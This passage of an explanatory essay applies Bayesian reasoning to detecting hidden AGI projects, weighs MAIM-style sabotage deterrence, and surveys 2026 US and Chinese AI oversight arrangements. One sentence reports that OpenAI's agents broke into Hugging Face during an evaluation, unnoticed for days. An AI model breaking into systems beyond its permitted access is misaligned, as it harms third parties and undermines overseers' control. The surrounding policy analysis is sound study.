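Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a foreign site belongs to a hidden AGI project. They then notice a sign, such as unexplained cooling equipment, that appears at 80 percent of hidden AGI projects and 20 percent of ordinary sites.

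Among 1,000 sites like this one, 50 would belong to hidden projects and 950 would not. The sign would appear at 40 of the hidden projects' sites and 190 of the ordinary ones. So only 40 of the 230 sites with the sign, or about 17 percent, would belong to hidden projects. The sign more than triples the probability, but the site is still probably ordinary because ordinary sites are so much more common.

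A second, independent sign of equal strength would appear at 32 of those 40 hidden projects and 38 of those 190 ordinary sites. The probability that a site with both signs is a hidden project would then be 32 out of 70, or about 46 percent. On ODNI's scale, that is a move from "very unlikely" to a "roughly even chance."

The same calculation is shorter with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

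new odds = old odds × (share of hidden projects with the sign ÷ share of ordinary sites with the sign)

The odds start at 1 to 19, and each sign multiplies them by 4, so the first sign raises the probability to 17 percent. If another agency then repeats the first report, the probability doesn't change, but an analyst who mistook the repeat for new evidence would raise it to 46 percent. This can easily happen when two agencies receive the same story from one foreign intelligence service and neither names its source.

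Two signs can also give some of the same information. A site with unusual cooling equipment will often use a lot of electricity, whatever its purpose. Suppose that, among sites with the first sign, 80 percent of hidden projects and 50 percent of ordinary sites also have the second. Finding the second sign then raises the probability that a site is a hidden project from 17 percent to only about 25 percent. Satellite pictures and electricity records come from different sources, but both may show only that the building contains a lot of machinery.

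Not finding a sign is also evidence. If analysts find the first sign but then search properly for the second and find nothing, the probability falls from 17 percent back to 5 percent.

Agencies still have to use judgment in choosing a starting estimate. If one agency starts at 1 percent and another at 20, the same two independent signs will raise the first agency's estimate to about 14 percent and the second's to 80. They could agree on all the evidence and still give the president opposite advice, so both should show him their starting estimates and explain how they chose them.

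### How sure must an agency be before it acts?

At 17 percent, it makes sense to order another satellite photograph but not to bomb the building. The right level for an alarm depends on what a government will do when it sounds, as a simple rule shows:

p = F ÷ (F + M)

Acting is worthwhile when the probability that a project exists is higher than p = F/(F + M), where F is the harm from acting when there is no project and M is the harm from failing to act when there is one. If ordering more photographs by mistake does 1 unit of harm and missing a real project does 99, analysts should order them at any probability above 1 percent. If a mistaken attack is as harmful as missing a project, a government should wait until the probability is above 50 percent. If the attack is nine times as harmful, it should wait until the probability is above 90 percent.

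In the example of 1,000 sites, an agency that investigates every site with the first sign looks at 230 sites, including 40 of the 50 hidden projects. If it waits for both signs, it investigates only 70 sites but misses 18 of the projects. The lower standard is probably better if the agency responds by collecting more intelligence, because the 190 false alarms mostly waste analysts' time, though a spy may also get caught or the other government may learn what the agency is looking for. If the agency responds with sabotage, even the higher standard would lead it to attack 38 ordinary sites.

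An agency should have several levels of alarm. A 17 percent chance might justify a search for new evidence, while a 46 percent chance might justify diplomatic questions or better protection for the government's own computer networks. Analysts should report the same probability whichever decision it will inform. If they exaggerate it because they fear missing a project, leaders may justify an attack with a figure that was meant to win more satellite time.

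### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a state that raced toward superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival can control it, because the rival may endanger everyone if it loses control and may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control. On this argument, other states will act before either happens, so the paper presents MAIM partly as a prediction of what great powers would do anyway.

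*Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares mutual deterrence favorably with a race. The threatened measures range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. In a race, each side tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own work, but mutual deterrence would slow both sides, which could leave more time to make the technology safe.

A state can use threats to deter a rival's AGI project only if it can tell when the rival has crossed a forbidden line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the lines must be clear and possible to monitor, and that each state must have the means and the will to carry out its threat. Security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage the work. It is hard to see how anyone could keep security within that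 range. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better protection could make sabotage impossible and leave states with only the threat of missile strikes, a dangerously unstable situation.

Uncertain intelligence makes the threat of attack a weaker deterrent and a more dangerous one. A state that attacked every site where it found both signs from the earlier example would attack 64 percent of hidden projects and 4 percent of ordinary sites. Rivals would still have a reason not to start a project, but a weaker one if they thought they could hide the signs. Because ordinary sites far outnumber hidden projects, more than half of the attacks would hit ordinary sites. A government that obeys the rules and still loses a commercial data center may conclude that there is no point in obeying them.

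The case for MAIM also lowers the standard of evidence for an attack. If leaders think that missing a rival's superintelligence would be ten times as bad as a mistaken attack, then under the rule above they should attack at any probability above about 9 percent. A single sign would be enough, since it gives 17 percent. Their rival could reason the same way about them. A better response to such high stakes is to look for a less harmful option while collecting more evidence.

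Supporters of MAIM could reply that the important projects won't be hidden. A project big enough to reach superintelligence first may need more chips than anyone could conceal, and the leading companies announce their data centers. That is a good answer to the worry about finding sites, but to decide when to act, a government would also have to know whether a data center was serving customers or training a forbidden model, and how close that model was to the prohibited level of capability. Satellites can't show either, so for now threatening to attack seems more likely to cause a crisis than to prevent one.

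### What governments had set up by December 2026

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play in overseeing it. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is around the beginning of February 2027.

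The force will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other AI failures. Its announced duties don't include estimating foreign progress toward AGI, although Clayton already oversees the agencies that would make those estimates. His new job could make their work harder, because Trump gave the force the task of keeping America ahead in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high." Analysts who report to him may notice that evidence of a fast-moving rival helps his case. ODNI's standards forbid them to shape a judgment to suit a policy, and they can complain to an ODNI official. An estimate that China was far behind would test how well these protections work.

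The force's name may also mislead. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had just ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, so a government paper on Chinese "super intelligence" may be about ordinary chatbots.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House wrote of "SI incidents" and Beijing of "AI incidents." In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release, according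 to Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

The two presidents met again in China that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

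The incident channel could make some false alarms less harmful, though it wouldn't let governments inspect AGI projects, and a government with a secret project would be unlikely to report it there. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. If such agents attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might take it for an American operation, and a quick explanation from Washington could matter a great deal.

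But Washington might not have an explanation to give. OpenAI took several days to realize that its agents were responsible for the July attack. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no federal law requires American AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill.

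Governments also have little capacity of their own to test models. The main American testing center has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Delo, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. Companies spend vastly more on the models, though testing a Chinese model that anyone can download costs far less than building one.

### Proposals for a warning system

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists options that would address some of these gaps. The government could define warning signs by what AI systems can do. It could also create a center for AI risks, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to bring together intelligence, planning and policy analysis. A center like this might have helped with Israel's reactor at Dimona, where different offices had different clues, but probably not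 with Iraq, where the agencies had largely the same evidence and drew the wrong conclusion.

The official who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025 makes a more detailed proposal in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). A council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would meet weekly to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including intelligence about foreign developers. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against them and the main gaps. The assessment would go to one White House official who could order more testing or convene an emergency response. The proposal requires no new agency or law.

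The council's greatest strength is that it would put technical experts in the same room as people who can direct intelligence collection. But American companies, which might gain from exaggerating the threat, would be helping to judge their Chinese competitors. The council would start by asking what the most dangerous plausible explanation for the signals is. That question is likely to produce many false alarms, which is acceptable when the response is a new test or another search. A council advising on sabotage would instead have to start by asking how common the same signals are at ordinary sites.
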